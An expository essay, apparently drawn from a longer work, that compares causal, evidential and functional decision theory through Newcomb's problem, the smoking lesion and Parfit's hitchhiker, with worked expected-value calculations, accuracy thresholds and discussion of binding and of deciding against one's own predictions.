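# Truth-telling and reliable predictors as tests of causal and evidential decision theory

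## Predictors and the three decision theories under test

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two leading philosophical accounts of rational choice. Under CDT, an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under EDT, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. In ordinary decisions the two rules nearly always pick the same act, since what makes an act good news is usually its effects. The rules pick different acts when somebody has forecast what the agent will do and has already treated the agent accordingly. Derek Parfit's stranded driver faces such a forecast. He cannot lie convincingly, so a stranger will rescue him only if he really would pay the promised reward afterwards.

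Work on such cases has also produced a newer family of rules called logical decision theories. On these theories, a choice is the output of a procedure that a predictor may also have worked out. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) gave the fullest statement of one of them, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argued for it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

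### Expected value and dominance

All three theories use expected value. An agent lists the acts open to her and the states the world might be in. She gives each combination of act and state a utility, a number that measures how much she wants that outcome. For each act, she then weights the utilities by probability and adds them up. In the cases below, one dollar stands for one unit of utility, so each additional dollar is worth the same to her.

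The theories disagree about which probabilities to use. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the difficulty with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather not have studied, so not studying *dominates* studying, meaning that it is better in every state. This is plainly a bad reason not to study, because studying raises her chance of passing. Suppose that chance is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. She values passing at 1 and failing at −8 if she has studied, and passing at 5 and failing at −2 if she has not. The expected value of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

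So an argument from dominance is safe only if the states are independent of the acts, and "independent" has more than one meaning. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning of the act doesn't change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's exam result depends on her studying in both senses, and followers of EDT and CDT agree that she should study. A predictor's forecast made yesterday is causally independent of today's act but not probabilistically independent of it, because the act is strong evidence of what the forecast was.

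### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast. This is the closed form of the problem, because she chooses before learning the forecast. In the open form, she sees what is in the boxes before she chooses.

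| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each figure in the bottom row is $1,000 higher than the figure above it. Two-boxing dominates.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out conditions that most writers leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, so she has to rely on things like an examination of the agent's brain or knowledge of the agent's history. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The agent then has ample time to think and may change her mind. This timing matters because if the agent did her thinking before the prediction, it might causally influence the prediction, and the contrast between the theories could disappear.

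"Reliable" also needs a definition, because the obvious one fails. Imagine that 990 people in every 1,000 take both boxes. A predictor who writes down "both" for everyone is right 99% of the time, has no skill whatever, and is wrong about every single one-boxer. Neal therefore defines accuracy as the chance of a correct forecast *given each act*:

P(forecast one | takes one) = P(forecast both | takes both) = R

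From here on, a reliable predictor is one whose forecast is much more likely to be right than wrong whichever act the agent chooses. Its accuracy may differ slightly between the two acts, but it must be high for both.

Neal adds the condition that nothing the agent knows about herself should give her reason to think that R is the wrong figure for her. An agent with good private reasons to believe that the predictor misreads people like her does not face Newcomb's problem, however accurate the predictor is about everyone else. Coin-tossing can cause a similar problem, because an agent who lets a coin decide knows something about her choice that the predictor could not have known. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that a predictor who foresees that the agent will randomise leaves the opaque box empty.

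### The evidential rule

An agent who follows EDT supposes that she has performed an act, revises her beliefs as she would on learning of it, and asks how well off she should then expect to be. In symbols, she picks the act *a* with the highest value of

E[U | A = a]

where E stands for expectation, U for utility and A for her act. If she has observed anything relevant, she conditions on that too. The quantity is undefined for an act to which she gives probability zero, so she must regard both acts as at least possible. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the contrast between the two theories in print in 1978, described what this formula measures as an act's news value.

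With a predictor who is 99% accurate, her sums are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box because people who do so have nearly always found the million in it, and she sees no reason to think she is an exception. She does not suppose that her choice puts the money there.

The predictor need not be anything like as good as 99%. Putting R in place of 0.99, the EDT agent takes one box whenever

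R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R. Moving the R terms together gives 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, so R > 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, each act has an expected value of $500,500 and she is indifferent. The threshold is so close to 0.5 because the million is a thousand times the sure $1,000, so one-boxing has to raise the probability of a full box by only 0.001 to make up for the $1,000 left behind. The threshold is higher when the ratio between the prizes is smaller. In some versions the large prize is only ten times the small one, and the threshold is 0.55.

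If the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT recommends one-boxing only when the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. A predictor who always predicts two-boxing has an accuracy of 0 for one-boxers and 1 for two-boxers. These add up to 1, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

It is less certain how closely people's intuitions follow these numbers. Nozick thought opinions would divide only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks many people would still take only one. At that accuracy, an EDT agent expects $600,000 from taking one box and $401,000 from taking both, so it clearly prefers one box.

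### The causal rule

There is more than one way to suppose that something is the case, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates. If we suppose that Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped their use, since nobody used them. If we suppose instead that Germany *had developed* them in 1944, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them and that Germany might have won the war. In the first case, we add a claim to what we already believe and adjust our other beliefs to fit, which is how an EDT agent supposes her acts. In the second, we imagine the world running as it did up to a point, then departing from its actual course and developing by its usual laws, which is how a CDT agent supposes hers.

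A common way to make this precise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as arrows in a graph. To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value from outside, cutting it off from its own causes, and then to work out what changes further down the arrows. Everything else stays as it was. Writing do(A = a) for an intervention that sets the act, the CDT agent picks the act with the highest value of

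E[U | do(A = a)]

again taking account of anything she has observed. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from the act to the forecast. Whatever probability *p* she gives to the opaque box being full, it is the same *p* in both calculations:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, whatever the value of *p* and however accurate the predictor. Even if the predictor is certain to be right, a CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or empty and that she would get $1,000 more by taking both. The textbook gives the example of a friend who can see into the opaque box and signals which choice would pay more. The friend would signal "both" whether the box was full or empty, so the agent can follow the advice without waiting for the signal.

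Pearl's graphs are one way to formulate the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces others, starting with one that Robert Stalnaker suggested to David Lewis in a 1972 letter. Stalnaker replaced the probability of a state given the act with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do this, that state would obtain". Lewis later had the agent weigh complete hypotheses about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. These versions can differ in special cases, but all lead to two-boxing here.

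### The functional rule and subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the method of intervention and change its target. On their view the agent's deliberation carries out a mathematical function, which takes in her beliefs and aims and puts out an act. She should ask what would follow if this function had one output rather than another. Writing F for the output of her decision function in the situation she is in, she picks the act with the highest value of

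E[U | do(F = a)]

The physical act changes along with F. So does anything else that reflects F, including a good forecast of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call two things *subjunctively dependent* when both reflect the output of the same function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, although no signal passes between them. The calculators need not share a history, since two species that never met might have built them. On this view, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the same function as the agent, just as the two calculators compute the same sum. She may occasionally err, as a calculator may if a cosmic ray strikes its circuits, and an accuracy of 99% allows for such errors.

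Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidence is not enough, because if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent considers what would follow from each output of her decision function. If the output is "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 and the expected value is $990,000. If the output is "both", the box is full with probability 0.01 and the expected value is $11,000. She therefore takes one box. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines that the predictor would probably have foreseen it, which doesn't require her to believe that anything travels back in time.

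Dominance also depends on what is held fixed. The argument that two-boxing dominates holds the forecast fixed and varies the act. An FDT agent instead holds fixed the match between forecast and act, and if the match is fixed, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance is not a neutral test, because the theories differ on what to hold fixed. A causal theorist need not be persuaded, because by the time of the choice the forecast is in the past, whereas the match is only a regularity.

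MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that the three rules also require different kinds of knowledge. An EDT agent could learn her probabilities by watching similar people choose and noting what they got. A CDT agent would in principle want a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns people to one box or two in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Nobody has described an equivalent for FDT. Logic determines a function's output for a given input, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible, such as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this gap. They assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on her decision function, and they say that learning how to draw one from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.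 The map is easy to guess in Newcomb's problem, but the formula above gives the agent no answer in problems where it is not.

### A correlation without a predictor

So far EDT and FDT have produced the same sums and the same choice, but they differ in the smoking lesion, a case due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this case, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Of those without the lesion, 1% develop the cancer. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Sjölander (2026) notes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians call this pattern confounding, in which a common cause produces an association between two things, here smoking and cancer, even if neither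 affects the other.

If we assume for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining has an evidential value of $990,000 and smoking has one of $11,000, so the EDT agent refrains. The CDT agent smokes for the extra $1,000 because smoking does not change her chance of cancer.

The FDT agent smokes too. A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, and whether it turns into cancer does not depend on the output of her decision function, so she gives cancer the same probability whether she imagines smoking or abstaining. With the predictor, she let the forecast vary with her decision because the forecast was about that decision. Gibbard and Harper held that one cannot consistently take one box and also smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a single rule that leads to both.

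The smoking lesion is a weak objection to EDT, however. EDT's defenders reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent who notices her own craving, or the lack of one, already has all the evidence the lesion can supply. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the problem is badly confused and recommend that philosophers stop using it. If everyone around the agent followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear, so she has to live among people who decide differently from her and not know that they do.

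### Dispositions, policies and binding

A predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction before the agent acts, but she can detect the agent's *disposition*, a standing tendency to act in a certain way if a certain situation arises. Agents may have a disposition for years without an occasion to act on it, and others may still reward or punish them for it.

A *policy* is a plan that fixes an act for each observation the agent might make. In the closed problem she observes nothing before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. If she could look into the opaque box first, she would have four policies to choose from, including "take one box if it is full and both if it is empty". Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT has the agent choose an output for the observation she has made, though they say they would prefer her to choose a whole policy. MacDermott and colleagues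 define FDT as choosing a whole policy.

*Binding* means doing something now that makes a later act certain or changes its payoff. For example, an agent might sign a contract to forfeit $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Two-boxing would then leave her $1,000 worse off than one-boxing, so she would take one box even under CDT.

Whether a CDT agent wants such a contract depends on when she would sign it. Before the predictor examines her, signing would cause it to forecast one-boxing and raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to sign. Once the predictor has filled the boxes and left, she would refuse to sign. In the smoking lesion, she would refuse a pledge to give up smoking at any date, because no pledge removes a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares take that difference as a sign that the two problems are not alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia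 of Philosophy, causal decision theorists say that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still irrational to take one box when the time comes.

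## The stranded driver who cannot lie: Parfit's hitchhiker

Unlike a disposition to take one box, which few people will ever need, a disposition to keep promises is useful all the time. In 1984, Derek Parfit used a case about promise-keeping to test a theory about self-interest. Decision theorists later adapted the case to test CDT and EDT, and in their version agents who follow either theory die in the desert.

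### The case in *Reasons and Persons*

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. He asked whether having this aim could make someone's life go worse. He set aside people who pursue their interests badly, such as a thief who keeps getting caught, because the fault is their own. He wanted a case in which someone makes no such mistakes and still does worse because of his disposition.

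Parfit calls the disposition *never self-denying*. A never self-denying person never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He need not be selfish. He may love his family and often act out of love without thinking of his own good, as long as he doesn't act against it when he sees a conflict.

Parfit's first example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is to write good books. She works until she collapses and then is depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she could become someone who never overworks only by caring much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. So it would be worse for Kate to be never self-denying, at least if happiness is what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks a good life is one in which people get what they most want can reply that Kate's overwork serves her strongest desire and so does not harm her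 interests. Parfit added the example of the driver stranded in the desert to persuade readers who hold this view.

A man is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers her a great reward to drive him home. He cannot pay her now, so he promises to pay when they arrive. The man is *transparent*, Parfit's term for someone who cannot deceive others, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he is never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay, and the stranger can tell. She drives on and leaves him in the desert for the night. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep his promises even when doing so was worse for him, she would have driven him home.

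Parfit did not take this to refute the Self-interest Theory. The theory does not require the man to be never self-denying. If he can make himself trustworthy, the theory implies that he has most reason to do so, because it would be better for him. Parfit compares a patient whose doctor tells him to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, nobody can blame the doctor's advice. Oddly, though, the theory implies that it can be rational for the man to become trustworthy but irrational for him to then keep his promise when doing so is worse for him.

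### The rescuer who reads faces

The man in Parfit's story has a car, so he is not really a hitchhiker. The name "Parfit's hitchhiker" goes with a later version, which Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in an online reference work, tells in full. The hitchhiker has almost run out of water and will soon die. Both she and the driver who stops are selfish and reason perfectly about strategy. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying small involuntary facial movements. He will take her to town if it is in his interest, but he does not want the trouble of suing her afterwards. He therefore asks whether she can honestly say that she will give him $1,000 from a cash machine when they get there. She says yes, he sees that she is lying, and he drives off.

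Arbital adds that he may ask further questions, such as whether she has really thought through what she will do, or whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will probably think another in town. The questions are meant to stop her from working up a sincere feeling in the desert that she expects to lose later.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the case against both causal and evidential decision theory in their paper on FDT. They replace Ekman with a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy, and they count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000. In an earlier version, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver asks for only $100.

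In the later version, the stranded driver risks death rather than an uncomfortable night. The rescuer can also make mistakes, which Parfit ruled out by having a blush give away any lie, so we can ask how good at reading people the rescuer has to be. Another attraction, according to Arbital, is that the rescuer wants his money and behaves as many people would, whereas the beings who fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem have no evident motive.

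### What the case assumes

Many people who hear the story say they would pay, and they may have good reasons unrelated to predictors. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, excludes those reasons by assuming that the hitchhiker cares only about getting to town and spending as little as possible. She has no wish to keep her promises or reward people who help her. If she expected to feel so guilty about not paying that she would give $1,500 to be rid of the feeling, then paying $1,000 would be the better act, and even a CDT agent would pay.

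The rescuer must also be unable to do her $1,000 or more worth of harm if she refuses to pay. This rules out lawsuits, threats, and damage to her reputation on that scale. Finally, she can do nothing in the desert to bind herself or otherwise change the choice she will face in town. When she arrives, she will be free to keep $1,000 or hand it over.

These assumptions are hard to keep in mind, which affects how much weight intuitions about the case deserve. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the case has moral overtones, because someone who refuses to pay betrays a person who saved her life. They suggest this as one reason why some philosophers would pay the driver but would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem with both boxes open, even though the two cases have the same structure. Parfit (2001) made a related concession when he criticised David Gauthier, who held that we should adhere to a disposition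 if its past benefits outweigh its future costs. Parfit allowed that this view has some appeal for promises, because people who have gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to act on that disposition even when it has become a burden. He thought the view made little sense for a disposition to ignore threats, where adhering to it could mean death. If the appeal is peculiar to promises, then some of the intuition in favour of paying comes from a concern for keeping promises, which the hitchhiker is assumed not to have.

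### The choice in town

It is easiest to start in town, because what the rescuer sees in the desert depends on what the hitchhiker would do after arriving. She has arrived safely, which is worth $1,000,000 to her, and is standing in front of the cash machine.

If she follows CDT, she compares the effects of the two acts. Paying leaves her with $999,000 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000. Nothing she does now can put her back in the desert, so she refuses.

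An EDT agent took one box in the closed version of Newcomb's problem because doing so was good evidence that the box was full. In town there is nothing left for such evidence to tell her, as she already knows that the driver rescued her. The news that she had paid would only be the news that she was $1,000 poorer. In symbols, her two values are

E[U | pays, rescued] = $999,000

E[U | refuses, rescued] = $1,000,000

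and she refuses too. It is the knowledge of her rescue that makes the difference. If an EDT agent had to settle the matter after the driver had made up his mind but before she knew what he had decided, she would choose to pay, since paying would still be evidence of rescue. A CDT agent would refuse even then, because her choice could not affect what the driver had decided.

An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of her decision function for the situation she is in, namely having reached town and owing $1,000. She uses the sight of the town only to identify which output she is choosing, while the other agents use it to rule out every possibility in which they are still in the desert. If her function's output for this situation were "refuse", she would have known in the desert that she would refuse, the driver would probably have seen it, and she would probably have died there. If the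 output is "pay", he probably takes her to town, so she pays.

Arbital describes two other logical decision theories that lead the agent to pay. Under timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT, she reasons much as above. Under updateless decision theory, she works out which policy is best overall, which includes "if I am in town, pay", and does not recalculate it when she sees the town.

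The Alignment Forum entry explains the link between the hitchhiker's act and the driver's forecast by her ability to predict herself. While she talks to the driver, she already has a model of how she will deliberate in town, which she uses to learn what she will do. If she is going to pay, the model predicts that she will, and she can truthfully say yes. On this account, the driver doesn't need a theory of how she makes decisions, because he can read her own forecast from her face.

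*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the driver as the predictor and contrasts him with a psychological twin, who acts as the agent does because the two have similar decision functions. A predictor can decide quite differently from the agent, since her decision function is only one of the inputs to his. An FDT agent takes account of the link between her decision function and the other party's in both cases, whereas a CDT agent ignores it, even if the predictor has direct access to the process that will produce her act. This matters because players in game theory commonly model one another.

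FDT has its own awkward feature here, because the hitchhiker counts the danger of dying in the desert as a reason to pay even when she is already at a cash machine in town. A causal theorist will object that she is paying $1,000 to avert a death that she knows did not happen. The FDT agent answers that agents who find this objection convincing seldom reach the cash machine, because the driver predicts that they will not pay and leaves them in the desert.

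### The conversation in the desert

In the desert, the CDT agent wants the ride far more than $1,000 and would gladly promise ten times as much. But she can foresee that in town she will compare $999,000 with $1,000,000 and keep the money. She says yes anyway, since she loses nothing by saying it, and the driver sees that her answer is false.

In the desert, the EDT agent would be delighted to learn that she was going to pay, because that would be excellent evidence that she would be rescued. But she cannot pay until she reaches town, and by then she already knows she has been rescued, so paying is no longer evidence of it.

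Neither the CDT agent nor the EDT agent makes a bad choice in the desert, because neither can hide what she will do later, whether she says yes, says no or keeps silent. The FDT agent also says yes, and the driver lets her in because her answer is true.

### What each disposition is worth

The theories agree about how much each disposition would be worth before the driver decides. Greene supposes that the hitchhiker has a 90% chance of rescue if she would pay and a 10% chance if she would not. Setting the value of being left in the desert at zero, the expected values are:

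Disposed to pay: 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100

Disposed to refuse: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The disposition to pay is worth $799,100 more than the disposition not to pay. A CDT agent who could bind herself to pay before speaking to the driver would give up to that amount to do so.

To find how accurate the driver must be for the disposition to pay to be the better one, let R be his accuracy, the same for payers and refusers. Someone disposed to pay gets the ride with probability R and ends up with $999,000. Someone disposed to refuse gets it only if the driver is wrong, with probability 1 − R, and ends up with $1,000,000. The disposition to pay is better when

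R × 999,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Moving the R terms together gives 1,999,000R > 1,000,000, so R > 0.50025. At the threshold, each disposition is worth about $499,750.

| Driver's accuracy | Disposed to pay | Disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 60% | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 90% | $899,100 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 |

The threshold in the closed form of Newcomb's problem was 0.5005, twice as far above one half as the hitchhiker's. The one-boxer gives up $1,000 whether or not the predictor has filled the opaque box, but the hitchhiker pays only if the driver has rescued her. At an accuracy near one half, this halves the expected cost of being disposed to pay.

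A driver may also be more accurate about one type of person than the other. If *p* is the chance of rescue for someone who would pay and *q* the chance for someone who would not, the disposition to pay is better when *p* × 999,000 is greater than *q* × 1,000,000, that is, when *p* is more than about 1.001 times *q*. If a driver rescues 95% of those who would refuse to pay and 95.2% of those who would pay, the hitchhiker still has reason to want the disposition to pay. If he rescues everyone, she does better by $1,000 as a refuser. So Arbital is right that the driver need not be as skilled as Paul Ekman. He can be just fairly good at reading faces, provided that the resulting change in her chance of survival is worth more to her than the fare.

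At 90% accuracy, being disposed to pay is better at any price below about $888,900. If the driver sets the price and knows that the hitchhiker would pay anything up to that limit, he could exploit this by demanding nearly all of it. She might do better with a disposition to pay $1,000 and refuse anything higher, but that would depend on how he responded to such people. The standard case leaves out this bargaining by fixing the price in advance.

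Yudkowsky and Soares use the gap between the two dispositions to argue for paying. CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to pay if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. Binding takes foresight and can cost money, but an agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act gets the same benefit without either.

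The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes binding oneself in advance from deciding later. A person who binds herself effectively turns her later self into an automaton, which will perform the act without deciding anything. Even if it is rational to set up the automaton, that does not show what someone who still has a decision to make should decide. Greene does not accept CDT's advice in such cases, but agrees that the two must be distinguished, because adding a binding act to the available acts creates a different decision problem. The argument from binding needs the further premise that one should treat an open choice as if one had already closed it in the most profitable way, and causal theorists deny this premise.

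### Whether he could simply decide to pay

Parfit considered a simpler solution. The stranded man can see that deciding to keep his promise would be better for him, because the stranger would then trust him and drive him home. It seems that even a man who is never self-denying could make that decision for his own good.

Parfit replied that the man could not decide to pay. The man knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. Parfit held that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man does decide to pay, he must believe that he will not still be never self-denying when the time comes. Parfit then assumed that the man would have this belief only if it were true, which excludes, for example, someone hypnotized into believing it falsely. Under that assumption, a man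 who can decide to pay is not, or will not remain, never self-denying. The man in the objection therefore has the better disposition, and Parfit had already said that such a person would get home.

The step most open to question is the claim that we cannot decide against our own forecasts. Hieronymi's draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) examines how predicting and deciding are related. Someone who predicts that she will lose a match has answered the question whether she will lose, relying on evidence such as her opponent's skill. Someone who decides to throw the match has answered the question whether to lose, relying on what she takes to count in favour of losing. Both expect to lose. Hieronymi holds that predicting, however much of it one does, never amounts to a decision, but she rejects the further idea, which she traces to Kant, that people must put their predictions out of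 mind to decide.

Her counterexamples are what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they want themselves to do. Suppose a close friend tells you that you will adopt a certain child. You trust your friend's judgment, so you are confident that you will. But the decision is momentous, and you have not yet made it because you do not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you do not need to suspend your confidence in the prediction, which if anything grows. So being certain that you will make a choice need not prevent you from making it.

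In Hieronymi's view, a decision is pointless when the outcome does not depend on it. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness whatever she does. Whether the illness will develop is uncertain, but she has nothing to decide about it. In the happy cases, the outcome is certain and still depends on the person's decision.

A trustworthy traveller expects to pay and would choose to pay, so his forecast doesn't prevent him from deciding to. The never self-denying man expects to refuse, but whether he pays still depends on him. He knows he could hand over the money at his front door, but he won't, because he can find no reason to and expects to find none later. He has an excellent reason to *have decided* to pay, because the decision would get him home, but that is a reason to make the decision, not to carry it out. The objection to Parfit treats this reason to decide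 to pay as if it were a reason to pay.

Hieronymi also discusses unhappy cases, in which people predict that they will decide badly. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, has strong reason to write a review and equally strong evidence that he will not write it. She thinks he should look for a strategy, such as a side bet that makes failure more expensive, and should turn down the invitation if he finds none. But she does not rule out resolving against a forecast. After an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father, he may do best to resolve that he will not. She would recommend such defiance to someone with a strong will who faces manipulation or fate, but she thinks it would be irresponsible for Procrastinate, because his will is the problem.

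If Hieronymi is right about Oedipus, Parfit's premise looks too strong, at least where the forecast is a confident belief rather than knowledge. But this does not help the stranded man. Suppose he somehow resolves to pay while still expecting to refuse. The stranger can see that he has resolved to pay but does not expect his resolve to last. His resolve gives her a reason to stop only if it makes him more likely to pay.

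This man also differs from Procrastinate. Hieronymi regards having to plan around one's own future decisions as a defect of agency, an ordinary kind of weakness of will. But the stranded man has to plan around a future self who is not weak-willed and who will do exactly what the man's own theory of rationality recommends. A CDT agent is in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, although they report that some of its defenders, including James Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. An FDT agent has no such conflict, because in town she chooses the act she hoped for in the desert.

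### What the rescuer needs to know

In Parfit's case, the stranger can see what the stranded man believes. Greene compares it with two cases in which dispositions or intentions are visible instead. Gauthier discusses two farmers whose crops ripen at different times, and he assumes that each is aware of the other's disposition to return help. John Broome imagines a shepherd whose flock must get past a wolf. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch only a scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or go over a cliff. The shepherd and the wolf would both do better if the wolf let the flock through in return for the juiciest lamb. The shepherd would hand over the lamb only once the flock was safe, and the wolf can read his intentions.

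Greene argues that all three cases have the same structure and that all three philosophers have misidentified what causes the trouble. If the stranger can see that the man sincerely believes he will pay, but she thinks he will change his mind on the way home, she has no reason to stop for him. If he believes he will refuse, but she thinks he is likely to change his mind, she may well pick him up. His present belief matters to her only as evidence of what he will do. The same goes for Gauthier's dispositions and Broome's intentions, since either can change before the time to act. A predictor also doesn't need access to someone's mind if she can predict him another way, such as from a long record of his behavior.

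For Greene, being transparent means being reliably predictable. He illustrates this with the 90% and 10% chances in the calculation above. If the two chances were equal, refusers would get the ride as often as anyone else and would save the fare.

Greene is right about the definition, but his criticism counts less against Parfit's case than against his use of the word. Parfit also stipulated that the man knows he is never self-denying and, in replying to the objection, that the man would believe otherwise only if it were true. Others can predict a man's conduct if his beliefs about it are accurate and his face reveals those beliefs.

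The later version needs a similar assumption, and Yudkowsky and Soares include it in passing when they suppose that their agents are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival. A lie detector registers whether the hitchhiker believes what she says. It predicts payment only as well as she can predict herself. If she is right about her future conduct 90% of the time, the driver reads her correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, then his forecast is correct with probability

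0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

The second term covers cases where two mistakes cancel out. If she has no idea what she will do and her guess is right only half the time, the result is 0.5 however good the lie detector is. At 0.5, the disposition to refuse is better by $500, so a CDT agent is at no disadvantage.

Greene also argues that the refuser does badly because of what she would later do, and he rejects two other explanations. Some causal theorists say that predictors of this kind reward irrationality. Greene points out that the driver does not care how the hitchhiker reaches her decision. A CDT agent who dreads the guilt of cheating will pay for reasons that CDT itself endorses, and she will get her ride. Frank Arntzenius and two colleagues suggested that rational agents suffer in such cases because they cannot bind themselves. Greene answers that an agent with enough charm could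 talk the driver into rescuing her whatever he predicted, yet nobody would conclude that CDT agents die in the desert for lack of charm.

This reading makes the case much less exotic, since much of ordinary life depends on other people's forecasts of what we will do. Greene's examples include getting married, being granted parole and obtaining a security clearance. He adds one in which the same person is both predictor and predicted. A runner who cannot face her usual four laps of the park promises herself that today she will run only three. She knows, however, that after three laps she is likely to judge that a fourth would be best. She therefore expects to run all four, and stays at home. She might try to make such promises believable by keeping a few of them. Greene doubts that this would work, since she would know why she was keeping them and could still expect to do whatever seemed best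 next time.

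## Newcomb's problem with both boxes open

When the hitchhiker stands at the cash machine, she already knows what the driver predicted, because he has brought her to town. A small change to Newcomb's problem puts the agent in the same position. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, imagined a subject who takes whatever is in the opaque box, learns what it is, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 from the other box too. Greene calls this an open Newcomb problem and gives an everyday example adapted from a story by James Joyce. A psychologist who is very good at predicting your choices stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a $1,000 bill. He tells you that last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. In the open version, you check your balance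 on your phone before you answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Gary Drescher's version, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Her prediction is limited to that case because some people might take both boxes if the million is there and only one if it is missing. A predictor who tried to predict how many boxes such a person will actually take could never be right. If she predicted one and filled the second box, he would take both, and if she predicted both and left it empty, he would take one.

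### What each theory recommends

A CDT agent who sees the million compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. An EDT agent also takes both because, like the hitchhiker in town, she already knows what was predicted. If the box is empty, both agents take the $1,000.

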